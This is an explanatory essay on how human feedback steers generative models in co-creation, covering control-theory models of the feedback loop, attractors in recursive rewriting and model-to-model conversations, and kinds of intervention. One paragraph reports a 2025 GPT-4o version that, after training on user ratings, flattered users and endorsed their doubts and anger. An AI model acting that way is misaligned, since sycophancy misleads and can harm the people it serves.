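# Steering human-AI co-creation through feedback, and the limits of human control

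## The co-creation loop and how its path is described

Human-AI co-creation is creative work that a person and a generative model do together, such as writing a story or designing a poster or product. A generative model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text, images or sound and then produces new material of the same kind. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) reviewed 134 papers on co-creation in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*. They count only work to which the AI contributes something creative, which excludes basic spell checkers. They sort the ways of exercising control by their place in a cycle of input, action, output and feedback. In practice this cycle repeats, because the model produces something, the person responds, and the model uses both the output and the response to produce its next output. This is the co-creation loop. A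 turn is one pass through the loop, made up of a model output and a human response.

According to *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singla, Ravichander and colleagues, 2026), an overview of a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, creative tasks are among the most common uses of AI models. Yet developers design models and interfaces mainly for automation. Even the newer creativity tests score models working alone, and it remains unclear whether models that score higher produce better work when collaborating with a person.

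### A story in five turns

Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for a story of about 300 words in which a lighthouse keeper finds a letter addressed to his predecessor. She wants a restrained tone. She also wants the letter to stay shut, but forgets to say so.

In the first draft, the keeper opens the letter and weeps. The writer replies that the keeper must never open it and that the tone should be colder. The second draft leaves the letter shut but adds a long paragraph about loneliness. She deletes the paragraph herself, pastes the shortened text back and asks for three possible endings. From the three endings in the third output, she picks the one in which the keeper returns the letter to its gap in the wall. The fourth output is the whole story with that ending, plus a sigh and a trembling hand she didn't ask for. She asks for plainer sentences, gets them in the fifth draft, and accepts it.

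Her correction, direct edit and choice among variants are all interventions, meaning things a person does at a turn to influence later outputs. They changed the context but not the model. The context is everything the model receives when it produces its next output: the request, the earlier drafts, her replies and usually some standing instructions from the developer that she cannot see.

### The loop in three equations

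Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe this loop with tools from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps aircraft and power grids on course by measuring what they do and correcting it. Their equations are:

aₙ = Φ(cₙ)

cₙ₊₁ = ψ(cₙ, aₙ, ιₙ)

ζₙ = Γ(aₙ)

The subscript n counts turns, starting from zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| cₙ | the context at turn n | c₀ is the writer's first request |
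| Φ (phi) | one complete run of the model | the production of a whole draft |
| aₙ | the output | a₀ is the draft with the weeping keeper |
| ιₙ (iota) | the person's intervention | ι₀ is "colder, and he never opens it" |
| ψ (psi) | the rule that makes the next context | the chat software adds the draft and the reply to the transcript |
| ζₙ (zeta) | the readout, a measured property of the output | the number of emotional words in the draft |
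| Γ (gamma) | the way of measuring it | counting those words |

Φ normally involves chance, because the model samples its words from a range of likely ones. The same context can yield different drafts.

In the simplest chat, ψ joins the old context, the draft and the reply end to end, but other rules are possible. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) studies models that receive their own output as the next input. It distinguishes an append rule, which keeps the history and adds to it, from a replace rule, which keeps only the latest output. Many working systems fall between the two, with a rolling window or a running summary. Under a strict replace rule, the writer's instruction about the letter would be gone after one turn, and only the draft could preserve the detail that the letter is closed. Two products built on the same model can therefore respond differently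 to the same reply if they use different rules.

The readout Γ depends on what the person cares about. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of a text and the number of cars in an image as examples. It uses an earlier version of the framework, which folds Φ and ψ into a single map. For a given readout, the reachable set is the values a person can obtain from one starting request, and the controllable set is the values they can obtain from nearly any starting request.

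### Why the person is a weak controller

A single step of the loop contains a great many smaller steps. Amo Alonso and Pavone arrange them along four nested axes, each running on a faster time scale than the one around it:

- **Interaction.** One step is a whole exchange, a draft and a reply.
- **Generation.** A language model of the usual kind builds the draft one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At Kaplanski's rough rate of 0.75 English words per token, a 300-word story takes about 400 steps. An image model of the diffusion type starts from noise instead and cleans up the whole picture repeatedly.
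- **Depth.** For each of those steps the model passes its activations, the numbers that represent the text internally, through a stack of layers.
- **Token.** Within a layer, the model combines information from different positions in the text, so that the last sentence can draw on the word "shut" in the first.

A step on any axis has to wait until the loops inside it have finished. By the time the writer objects to the weeping keeper, the model has made some 400 passes through its layers. As Amo Alonso and Pavone put it, "the inner loops have already run to completion". In their formalism, the controller observes only ζₙ and acts only through ιₙ. Engineers call this output feedback, and it is harder to work with than state feedback, where the controller can measure and adjust the internal state directly.

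The formal version is a little too harsh, since a writer reads the whole draft and not just a count of emotional words. But she still has to infer causes from results. If the next draft contains snow, she can guess that "colder" worked as a remark about the weather, but the draft is her only evidence. She also can't be sure what the software has kept in the context. Zhang and colleagues separate agency, the intention that starts and directs an action, from control, the concrete means of carrying it out. The writer has plenty of agency, because she decides what the story should be, but her means of control are a text box and whatever editing tools the product offers.

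Some products now let users intervene before an answer is finished. For longer requests, ChatGPT can show an outline of its plan, and users can add instructions or change direction while it is still answering. OpenAI announced this feature in *Introducing GPT-5.4* in March 2026. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes an experimental version in which the experimenters stop the model partway through its written reasoning and insert a message. The model then continues from the original question, the partial reasoning and the new message. Interruption can worsen the answers of models that weren't trained for it. In *SteerSearch* (2026), models trained only on single search queries did worse when the same multi-step question arrived in pieces during the answer. Interruption lets people give feedback sooner, but their message still reaches the model as text in its context,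 as it would between answers.

### Three things called feedback

Feedback here means a response given within a working session, such as the writer's "colder." It changes the context but not the model. The term has two other common uses.

Some feedback becomes preference data for retraining. If the writer had clicked thumbs-down on the first draft, the click alone would not have improved the second, but it might have joined many other ratings in a later round of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That version flattered people and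 endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Feedback used this way changes the model for everyone, including people who never rated a response.

The other use concerns direct changes to a model's activations while it runs. In one method that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, a controller estimates a feature such as sentiment from the activations at each layer. The controller acts only if the estimate lies outside a chosen band, adding the smallest shift to the activations that brings the estimate back. This is state feedback, and it requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary chatbot users lack. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat both retraining and run-time correction as feedback, acting on different states that change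 at different speeds. The model's weights (its learned parameters) change the slowest.

### Describing the path

To track where a piece of work is going over many turns, researchers usually turn each version into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that an embedding model places texts with similar meaning close together and texts with different meaning far apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when their directions have nothing in common. The trajectory is the sequence of outputs plotted as points in the embedding space, so the writer's five outputs make a trajectory of five points.

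An attractor is an output, or a small set of outputs, toward which the loop tends from many starting points. Its basin is the set of states that lead the loop there. If the writer had typed only "improve this" at each turn, and many different first drafts had led to a weeping keeper, the weeping keeper would be an attractor.

The mathematical definition of an attractor is stricter. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines a set of a model's internal states as an attractor if every path from some region around the set comes arbitrarily close to it as the number of steps grows without limit. A fixed point is the special case of a state that further steps leave unchanged. Conversations end after a few dozen turns at most, so nobody can observe such a limit in them. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language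 Models*, Tacheny (2025) instead uses a working definition based on an unbroken stretch of outputs. Each output must be sufficiently similar to the one before, and all must stay within a set distance of their average, with a few exceptions allowed for noise. He treats that average as the attractor. The result depends on the thresholds the researcher sets, and it shows only that the work stayed in a region for a while, with no guarantee that it would stay longer.

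Chance also affects which attractor a prompt leads to. Kaplanski ran pairs of 30-step loops on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, starting both from the same prompt and intervening in neither. Under the append rule, the two runs ended in different clusters of outputs about 35% of the time. If a loop ends differently after an intervention, that is therefore weak evidence that the intervention caused the change, unless we know how often the ending changes without one.

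Drift is gradual movement of the outputs away from what the person originally asked for. Tacheny measures something close to it, comparing each output with its predecessor (local drift) and with the starting text (global drift). Neither measure shows whether the person wanted the movement. The second draft of the lighthouse story moved away from the first because the writer asked for a change. The trembling hand in the fourth draft was drift, since she had asked for restraint from the start. An intervention may be meant to hold the trajectory in place, take it somewhere chosen, or merely break its pattern, so judging it requires knowing the person's aim as well as the distances.

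### What embeddings miss

Tacheny calls the embedding a projection used for measurement and does not claim that it is the true state of the process. The projection loses some distinctions that an author cares about. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, identical except that one says funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. A passage in which a lighthouse keeper opens the letter could therefore measure as almost identical to one in which he does not.

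Length can also distort similarity scores. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. With DeBERTa, a widely used language encoder, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 as the excerpts grew, although the comments and their topics stayed the same. The rise was even larger with BGE, an encoder trained specifically to compare sentences, from 0.452 to 0.612, while another, mpnet, stayed nearly flat at 0.125 to 0.151. A story that gains a paragraph at each turn could thus seem to be settling down when it is only getting longer. A raw score also means little unless the encoder is known, since 0.9 is ordinary for unrelated comments under DeBERTa but would be remarkable under mpnet.

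Plot is harder still. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two short stories was more like a third in theme, course of action and outcome. In their training example, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds it and returns it. In one candidate story, a man loses his backpack and finds it himself. In the other, a man loses his engagement ring while swimming, and a stranger retrieves it for him. The ring story is the right answer because someone else returns the lost item, even though a backpack is more like a purse. On 400 such comparisons, the best embedding system matched the human verdict 72% of the time and a simple sentence encoder 58.5% (guessing would give 50%).

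Hatzel and colleagues kept only cases on which two language models disagreed, so these rates understate how well embeddings do on easy comparisons. People also found the cases hard, with an estimated accuracy of 78% for a single annotator. The winning system was also helped by first extracting a description of the course of action and embedding only that. These results suggest that a writer could use an embedding to track broad changes in subject and style, and a separate readout for anything the plot depends on, such as whether the keeper opens the letter.

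## Where a generative system goes when nobody steers it

To judge how a person's feedback changes a piece of work, we need to know how the work would have developed without it. Researchers test this by leaving the intervention ιₙ in the loop equations empty, or making it identical at every turn, and feeding each output back in as the next input. Most use a replace rule, so the model receives only a fixed instruction and the latest output. The closest everyday case is a writer who types only "improve this" at every turn, although an ordinary chat would also keep her earlier drafts.

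### Pictures into captions and back

In a paper in the journal *Patterns*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected an image generator to a model that describes images. The generator made a picture from a sentence, the other model described it, and the description became the next prompt. They ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each, at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. About 12 motifs kept recurring. The researchers called them "visual elevator music" and compared them with the art in hotels and stock photo frames.

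According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), most loops changed gradually and a few abruptly. The overall pattern held when the team changed the randomness or used other generators and describers. In runs of 1,000 rounds, most loops had settled into a motif by about round 100. A few jumped to a different motif after several hundred rounds, for unclear reasons.

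A plausible explanation is that captions leave things out, and the generator fills the gaps with whatever usually goes with the words it receives. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, for example, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) started from photographs of people and told the describer to report only what the person was doing or feeling, in at most 50 to 60 words. Most of the descriptions used "person" or "they" and mentioned neither age nor sex. The people the generator drew were younger than those in the photographs and, mainly in the loops about emotions, more often looked female.

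Successive rounds in these loops were so alike that Dogan and colleagues ran only one round per photograph in their large experiments. Those experiments therefore measure the first shift away from the photograph, not where a hundred rounds would lead. The team also used the describing model to label ages and sexes, so the model's labelling errors may account for part of the shift.

Artists built loops like these before scientists counted the results. Negueruela del Castillo, Neri and Ballesteros Zapata (2024), in *Mimesis and Machinic Agency*, mention a 2017 video installation by Jake Elwes as a precedent. In a later artwork by Kühr, described in *Patterns that Connect*, the loop often arrived at "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink". Kühr attributes this to a hidden "machine culture" that persists through data and training. This image is unlike typical hotel art, which is a first hint that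 different loops end in different kinds of images.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

Rewriting a text loses much less at each step than captioning a picture does, but small changes in the same direction add up. Alexander writes in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that recursive structures "make tiny biases accumulate". Suppose each rewrite moves a story 5% of the remaining distance toward a model's usual level of cheerfulness. Few readers would notice the change after one rewrite, but the story would have covered 40% of the distance after ten and 92% after fifty.

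Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of accumulation in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They used transmission chains, a method Bartlett introduced in 1932, in which each participant passes a text on to the next. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had already used such chains to look for human-like biases in language models. Perez and colleagues added a way to estimate where a chain is heading and how strongly it is pulled there.

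They gave 20 human-written texts to six models, with an instruction to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each chain ran for 50 steps, and five repetitions of every combination made 1,800 chains. At each step the team measured the text's toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty (roughly, the years of schooling a reader needs). For every combination of model, task and property, they then fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

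final = I + s × initial

The attractor's position is I / (1 − s), the value that the chain would leave unchanged, and its strength is 1 − s. In an invented example on the positivity scale, which runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, so the position is 0.5 and the strength is 0.8. A gloomy text at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one at 1 ends at 0.6. If s were 1 and I were 0, every text would keep its original positivity and there would be no attractor.

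Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. "Continue" had the strongest, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to nearly zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them. Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after training to follow instructions, and found that this training lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. Developers therefore partly determine where a chain goes, even if they only ever check single answers.

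A single answer can mislead. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output looked less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

The strength score measures how little a chain's ending depends on its starting value, so a chain whose endings were scattered at random would also score 1. A single line also gives only one position, even when the endings form two groups. The positivity of texts from the two Llama models split this way, and the estimated position may then fall between the groups, where there are few texts.

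### Steady meaning, alternating words

The instruction to rephrase had the weakest pull on Perez and colleagues' four properties, presumably because it tells the model to keep the meaning. The wording can still change. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, always working from the latest version. The wording went back and forth between phrasings, even though an ordinary sentence has many possible paraphrases. In one example, GPT-4o-mini rewrites a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. The filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in the seventh version, "acts as a protection" in the eighth, and "serves as a safeguard" again in the ninth.

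Wang and colleagues measure the two-step cycle with a periodicity score, τ (tau):

τ = 1 − [1 / (M − 2)] × Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summing from i = 3 to M

Here M is the number of rounds, Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is an edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1. If every version were identical to the one two rounds earlier, τ would be 1. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, Mistral-7B 0.71, Llama3-8B 0.72, GPT-4o 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. Wang and colleagues put the distance between a text and a direct paraphrase at 0.68, so τ would be only 0.32 if versions two rounds apart differed that much.

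Wang and colleagues rule out another explanation for a high τ, that the text had stopped changing, by comparing every version with every other. The even-numbered versions resemble one another, as do the odd-numbered ones, and the differences between the two groups are larger.

The researchers' explanation is that paraphrasing works in both directions. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model that receives B and has to change the wording may well produce A again, even though it never saw A. Their perplexity measurements fit this. A text has low perplexity when the model gives its words a high probability. Over the rounds, perplexity fell for each new version given the previous one. It also fell for the previous version given the new one, where it had started high. The ten candidate paraphrases they sampled in each round also became more alike.

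Part of the effect may come from the design, because the researchers passed on the most probable of the ten candidates each time, which favours predictable text. A person choosing among variants might pick an unusual one. The cycle also appeared in other tasks that can be undone or repeated. For paragraphs, τ was 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for clarifying and 0.87 for translating back and forth, but only 0.65 for turning informal text into formal text. Attempts to break the cycle weakened it by different amounts.

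Tacheny seems at first to contradict this. He distinguishes three regimes, using clusters (unbroken stretches of similar outputs):

- A loop is *contractive* if, from some step on, its outputs stay within a single cluster.
- It is *oscillatory* if they alternate among a finite set of recurring clusters.
- It is *exploratory* if they keep moving and never settle.

He ran two loops of 50 steps on the same small DeepSeek model, both starting from "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one, he instructed the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning exactly, and in the other, to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

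The paraphrase loop was contractive. On a similarity scale that Tacheny adjusted to match human judgements, successive sentences averaged above 0.85, and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. The strictest clustering threshold divided the loop into five successive clusters, and the loosest put all 50 steps into one. The negation loop was exploratory. Its successive sentences averaged below 0.5, their similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and they formed no cluster at any threshold he tried. He observed no oscillation in either loop. Both loops used the same model and first sentence, so the instruction must account for most of the difference, although one run of each is weak evidence.

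Tacheny prints every sentence of the paraphrase loop, and the wording shows the two-step cycle. From the third sentence to the thirteenth, music bridges cultural divides in the odd-numbered sentences and transcends cultural boundaries in the even-numbered ones. The same alternation returns from the eighteenth to the twenty-fourth. His embeddings measure meaning, and the two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so the alternation stays inside a cluster. Wang and colleagues count characters, so they would detect it. The two findings are compatible because a loop's meaning can stay fairly steady while its wording alternates between two versions.

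Text that stays "fairly steady" can still drift. Tacheny's original sentence has 11 words, and the final version has 27. "Generations" has become "time zones", and music now creates "a profound, shared emotional experience", which nobody had asked for.

Computer code allows a stricter test, because it is easy to check whether a program has returned to exactly the same state. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026), models repeatedly fixed bugs in a program until it stopped changing or entered a cycle. When the model had to name a passage and supply its replacement, instead of rewriting the whole file, runs took significantly longer to settle and the cycles were much longer, probably because this format allowed only one fix at a time. Programs sometimes stopped changing without the model's approval, because the replacement was identical to the original passage or the passage the model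 named was not in the file.

The study also offers the hypothesis that models "fix" working code because they may have learned only one of the many correct ways to write it, and so treat the others as mistakes. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of programs repeatedly mutated by a language model, lists related findings from repeated refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and from chains of translation.

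### Two models in conversation

A rewriting loop brings in nothing new, but in a conversation someone replies, and researchers can use a second model for that. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two older models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, in versions without chat training. Each model read only the other's latest output, which was at most 50 tokens long. The researchers ran 50 conversations, each from an opening sentence, and 35 became repetitive within 25 exchanges. One of these began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of local places the speaker liked to visit, including the pharmacy, the post office and the bank. The other 15 conversations did not become repetitive, but some drifted far from their subject, occasionally into computer code or columns of numbers.

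Newer chat models seldom fail so crudely. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes conversations in which two copies of a model talked for 30 turns on any topic they chose. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to start building things. In one exchange they kept refining a template for a "Growth Contract", each asking the other for personal details that neither had. One commenter ran the transcripts through a compression program, which shrinks repetitive text the most. Trinity Large's transcripts shrank 57-fold, and GPT-5.2's about 11-fold. Another commenter warned against reading these endings as the models' preferences, since a series of local habits could also produce them.

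The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises Anthropic's report that in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model, the talk went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. It took time to develop, however. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* recounts that models that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual part began. Many working sessions with a person are also short, so an attractor that takes thirty turns to reach may hardly matter in them.

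Later Claude models ended up elsewhere. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's tests from April 2026, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, with several phrasings of an instruction to act freely. These were the most common topics:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | consciousness | about 35% |
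| Claude Opus 4.6 | performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty | about 50% |

According to Section 7 of the same summary, 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations ended in coherent talk about the conversation itself, without collapsing into emojis. How often a model reaches its attractor depends a good deal on what the researcher counts. The 35% for Opus 4 and the earlier 90% are not directly comparable, because one figure counts a main topic and the other a sequence of phases.

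### What the destination depends on

Where a generative system ends up seems to depend on the particular combination of model, task and prompt, so the elevator music doesn't show that generative systems in general have a fixed destination. With the same model and first sentence, Tacheny's two instructions gave opposite regimes. With the same instruction, Perez and colleagues' models pushed the length of a text in different directions, and one company's models settled on different topics within about a year.

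Ko and Geiping tested the role of the model most directly. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes with a copy of themselves and sometimes with a different model, and compared embeddings of the final responses. They tried to show that each model has its own region by dividing the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endpoints, and they took a score above 1 as evidence of separation. All eight scores pass, from 1.50 to 4.08, but so would any data. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can never be less than 1. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight scores are lower than that.

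Their other results are more convincing. Conversations that began with the same statement diverged visibly depending on the model, and the selected debates that they repeated three times returned to similar regions. The pattern also held when neutral discussion replaced the debate. The text differed between models too. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judging model rated Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself, and the next highest, Qwen 3.5, at 0.116.

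Some tendencies, however, are evidently common to many models. When Wang and colleagues alternated among four models within one series of paraphrases, the two-step cycle persisted, and texts from other models became steadily more predictable to Llama3-8B. Hintze and colleagues saw the same overall pattern after replacing their models with others. Models may share these tendencies because they learned from much the same text and developers trained them toward similar preferences. A drift toward predictable, inoffensive material may be one such tendency, but it doesn't determine whether the result is a hotel picture, a bathroom or a Growth Contract. With an instruction such as Tacheny's negation, a loop may not settle at all.

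Where an unsteered model ends up also partly depends on what the other participant says. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model had debated a copy of itself. Some models moved much more than others. On a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it does with its own copy, and 1 means that it goes all the way to its partner's usual endpoint, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. The models also moved a long way in directions that led toward neither endpoint, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. Chains that include people are different, because people bring their own aims and biases.

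A participant can also be present and contribute almost nothing. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic describes conversations with a user who only ever writes "hi". For about seven turns, the model replied with confusion and remarked on the pattern. It then wrote stories, fun facts or newsletters, which grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns and often built to a climax at a round number. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emojis, or to "hi". The user's messages didn't indicate what to write next, so the model had little to work from except its own earlier output.

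## Stabilising, redirecting and disrupting interventions compared

A user who writes only "hi" leaves the path of the work to the model. Someone who wants to influence that path can try to hold it, turn it or break it:

- A *stabilising* intervention keeps the trajectory near a region that the work has already reached or that the person has specified.
- A *redirecting* intervention moves the trajectory to a different region, which the person has chosen.
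- A *disrupting* intervention breaks the current pattern without fixing where the trajectory goes next.

These definitions depend on a message's effect on the path, whatever its wording. *Cognitive Trajectory Modeling* (Davis, 2026), a theoretical paper, instead classifies what the participant is doing. It scores each moment +1 if the participant is exploring possibilities, −1 if they are committing to one and carrying it out, and 0 if they are waiting. The running total gives a curve that rises during exploration and falls during commitment. This curve describes the person but not the draft. The writer of the lighthouse story could explore for ten turns while the model kept returning the same weeping keeper.

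### How to tell them apart

Stabilising, redirecting and disrupting interventions differ in how they affect the spread and location of the outputs, and in what happens to both once the intervention stops. Tacheny measures location by the average embedding, and spread, which he calls dispersion, by the largest value of 1 minus the similarity between any output and that average. In his paraphrase loop about music, the middle of his three clustering thresholds gives two clusters, covering steps 0 to 18 and 21 to 50. The spread fell from 0.18 in the first cluster to 0.15 in the second, and their centres had a similarity of 0.89. The outputs therefore shifted and became slightly less spread out without anyone steering the loop.

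Tacheny measures spread along a single run. Comparing several repeats of the same turn from the same context also helps in judging an intervention, because after a disruption each run can settle tightly but far from the others.

| Kind | Spread | Location | After the intervention stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising | stays small or shrinks | stays near the wanted region | the work stays if the region is an attractor, and otherwise leaves |
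| Redirecting | may grow during the move, then shrinks | moves to the chosen region | the work stays if it has entered a new basin, and otherwise returns |
| Disrupting | grows, especially between repeated runs | leaves the old region in no fixed direction | each run settles somewhere, possibly where it started |

Kaplanski comes closest to applying the last test. In each of 200 loops that continued a text for 30 steps, he inserted at step 15 about 400 tokens from a late stage of another loop of the same kind. In 69 of them, the text immediately moved to a different cluster. By the end, 32 of the 69 were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 were somewhere else. If he had checked only the next output, he would have counted all 69 as successes. Even the 32 aren't redirections in the full sense, since nobody had chosen their destination. Some of the 24 may have drifted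 by chance, as loops often do without any insertion.

It is also hard to tell when an intervention has stopped. These loops kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so the inserted text dropped out of the context after 10 to 15 steps. When Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history, 29% of all runs stayed in the new cluster until the end, compared with 16% before. In an ordinary chat, the writer's "colder" can likewise keep influencing the drafts long after she last typed it. A stricter test would be to paste the latest draft into a new chat, ask for a neutral revision and see whether the coldness survives.

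### One sentence with three effects

Suppose a story is already as bleak as the writer wants, but each revision makes it slightly warmer. If she types "make it darker" each time, she offsets the change and keeps the tone where it is. This is a stabilising intervention, and the story will become warmer again if she stops.

If the draft is instead a cosy comedy about a forgetful keeper, and she wants a ghost story, the same sentence may turn it into one. The sentence has redirected the work if the draft is still a ghost story after later revisions.

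Now suppose she has ten nearly identical drafts about loneliness and no particular alternative in mind. She types "make it darker" and regenerates three times. In one version the keeper drowns, in another the lamp fails during a storm, and in the third he turns out to have killed his predecessor. The instruction has disrupted the pattern, but she still has to decide which direction the story should take.

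An intervention's timing may matter as well as its content. In Kaplanski's simulated dialogues between a curious user and a helpful assistant, an off-topic insertion of 80 tokens changed the final cluster in 78% of runs when it came at step 15 of 30, but in 52% when it came at step 25. He interprets this as the conversation becoming harder to redirect. But the late insertion had only a few steps left to take effect, and each timing was tested in only 50 runs. In loops that simply continued a text, a 200-token insertion taken from another loop worked about equally well early and late.

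### A two-basin example

A small invented system makes the differences easier to calculate. It is an illustration only, fitted to no real model or conversation:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.5(xₜ − xₜ³) + uₜ

Let xₜ be the tone of the draft at turn t, where −1 is a cosy story and +1 is a dark one, and let uₜ be the push from the writer's feedback. When uₜ is zero, the middle term moves any moderately negative value to −1 and any moderately positive value to +1. These values are attractors, and 0 is the boundary between their basins. A draft at exactly 0 would stay there, but a small deviation grows by about half each turn.

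**Redirecting.** The story is at −1 and the writer wants it at +1. With a steady push of 0.15, it moves to about −0.79 and stalls, because the pull back toward −1 equals the push. If she stops pushing, it returns to within 0.01 of −1 in two turns. The pull is strongest at −1/√3 (about −0.58), where it reaches 0.192, so a steady push has to be larger than that to move the story past that point.

A push of 0.25 each turn is enough to move the story past zero, but only on the tenth turn, when it goes from −0.105 to 0.093. If she stops pushing then, the story continues to +1 by itself, but if she stops one turn earlier, it slides back to −1.

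| Push per turn | First turn above 0 | Total push needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | never | – |
| 0.20 | 35 | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.10 | 1 | 1.1 |

Gentle feedback therefore takes more total pushing than firm feedback, because part of the push at every turn goes into counteracting the pull. The effect of a push also depends on where the story is. A single push of 0.25 has no lasting effect at −1 but decides the outcome at −0.105. If the writer keeps pushing after the crossing, the story overshoots her target and stays near 1.19 until she stops.

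Strength and duration trade off in a similar way in other systems with a tipping threshold. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, studied what happens when conditions slowly pass such a threshold and then turn back. The system escapes tipping if, approximately,

d × R × t² ≤ 16

where R is the furthest that conditions go beyond the threshold, t is the time they spend beyond it, and d reflects how fast the system recovers when it is close to the threshold. Staying beyond it for twice as long therefore means that the system tolerates only a quarter of the excess. In a simple model of the Indian monsoon, the threshold is a planetary reflectivity of about 0.53. The monsoon recovered when reflectivity exceeded this by up to 0.02 for 11 time units, but shut down at an excess of 0.03 for 13.3.

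The writer wants to cause tipping, which climate scientists regard as a danger. The formula assumes a push that rises and falls slowly and smoothly, so it can't predict the tenth turn in her case. But it supports the same point about persistence, since briefly exceeding a threshold may have no lasting effect.

Ritchie and colleagues also show that random disturbances can tip a system whose conditions never reach the threshold, so weak feedback can still be useful. The steady push of 0.15 moves the boundary from 0 to about −0.34, while the story rests at −0.79. A chance variation of a little over 0.45 is then enough to take the story across the boundary, compared with more than 1 without the push, provided that the writer keeps pushing until the story is past 0. A writer who asks mildly for a darker story and regenerates several times may therefore get one, even though no single request was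 strong enough.

**Stabilising.** Suppose she wants a tone exactly between cosy and dark, at 0, where the story does not rest by itself. She can correct each draft in proportion to its error, with uₜ = −kxₜ. Near 0 this gives

xₜ₊₁ ≈ (1.5 − k)xₜ

The error shrinks only if 1.5 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0.5 and 2.5. At k = 1 the error roughly halves at every turn. At k = 0.3 the correction is too weak, and the story drifts to 0.63 or −0.63, depending on which side of the target it started. At k = 2.6 each correction overshoots by more than the last, so an error of 0.2 becomes −0.22, then 0.25, −0.29 and 0.33. The range is narrower for large errors. For instance, k = 2.4 works only while the draft is within about 0.45 of the target.

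A user who responds to a slightly too warm draft with "utterly bleak", and then to the resulting horror story with "much lighter", is overcorrecting because k, the size of the correction relative to the error, is too large. Smaller requests would work better. Amo Alonso and Pavone contrast their run-time controller, which intervenes only when the output is outside a chosen range, with methods that add a fixed shift whether or not the output needs it. A person can follow the controller's rule by leaving an acceptable draft alone.

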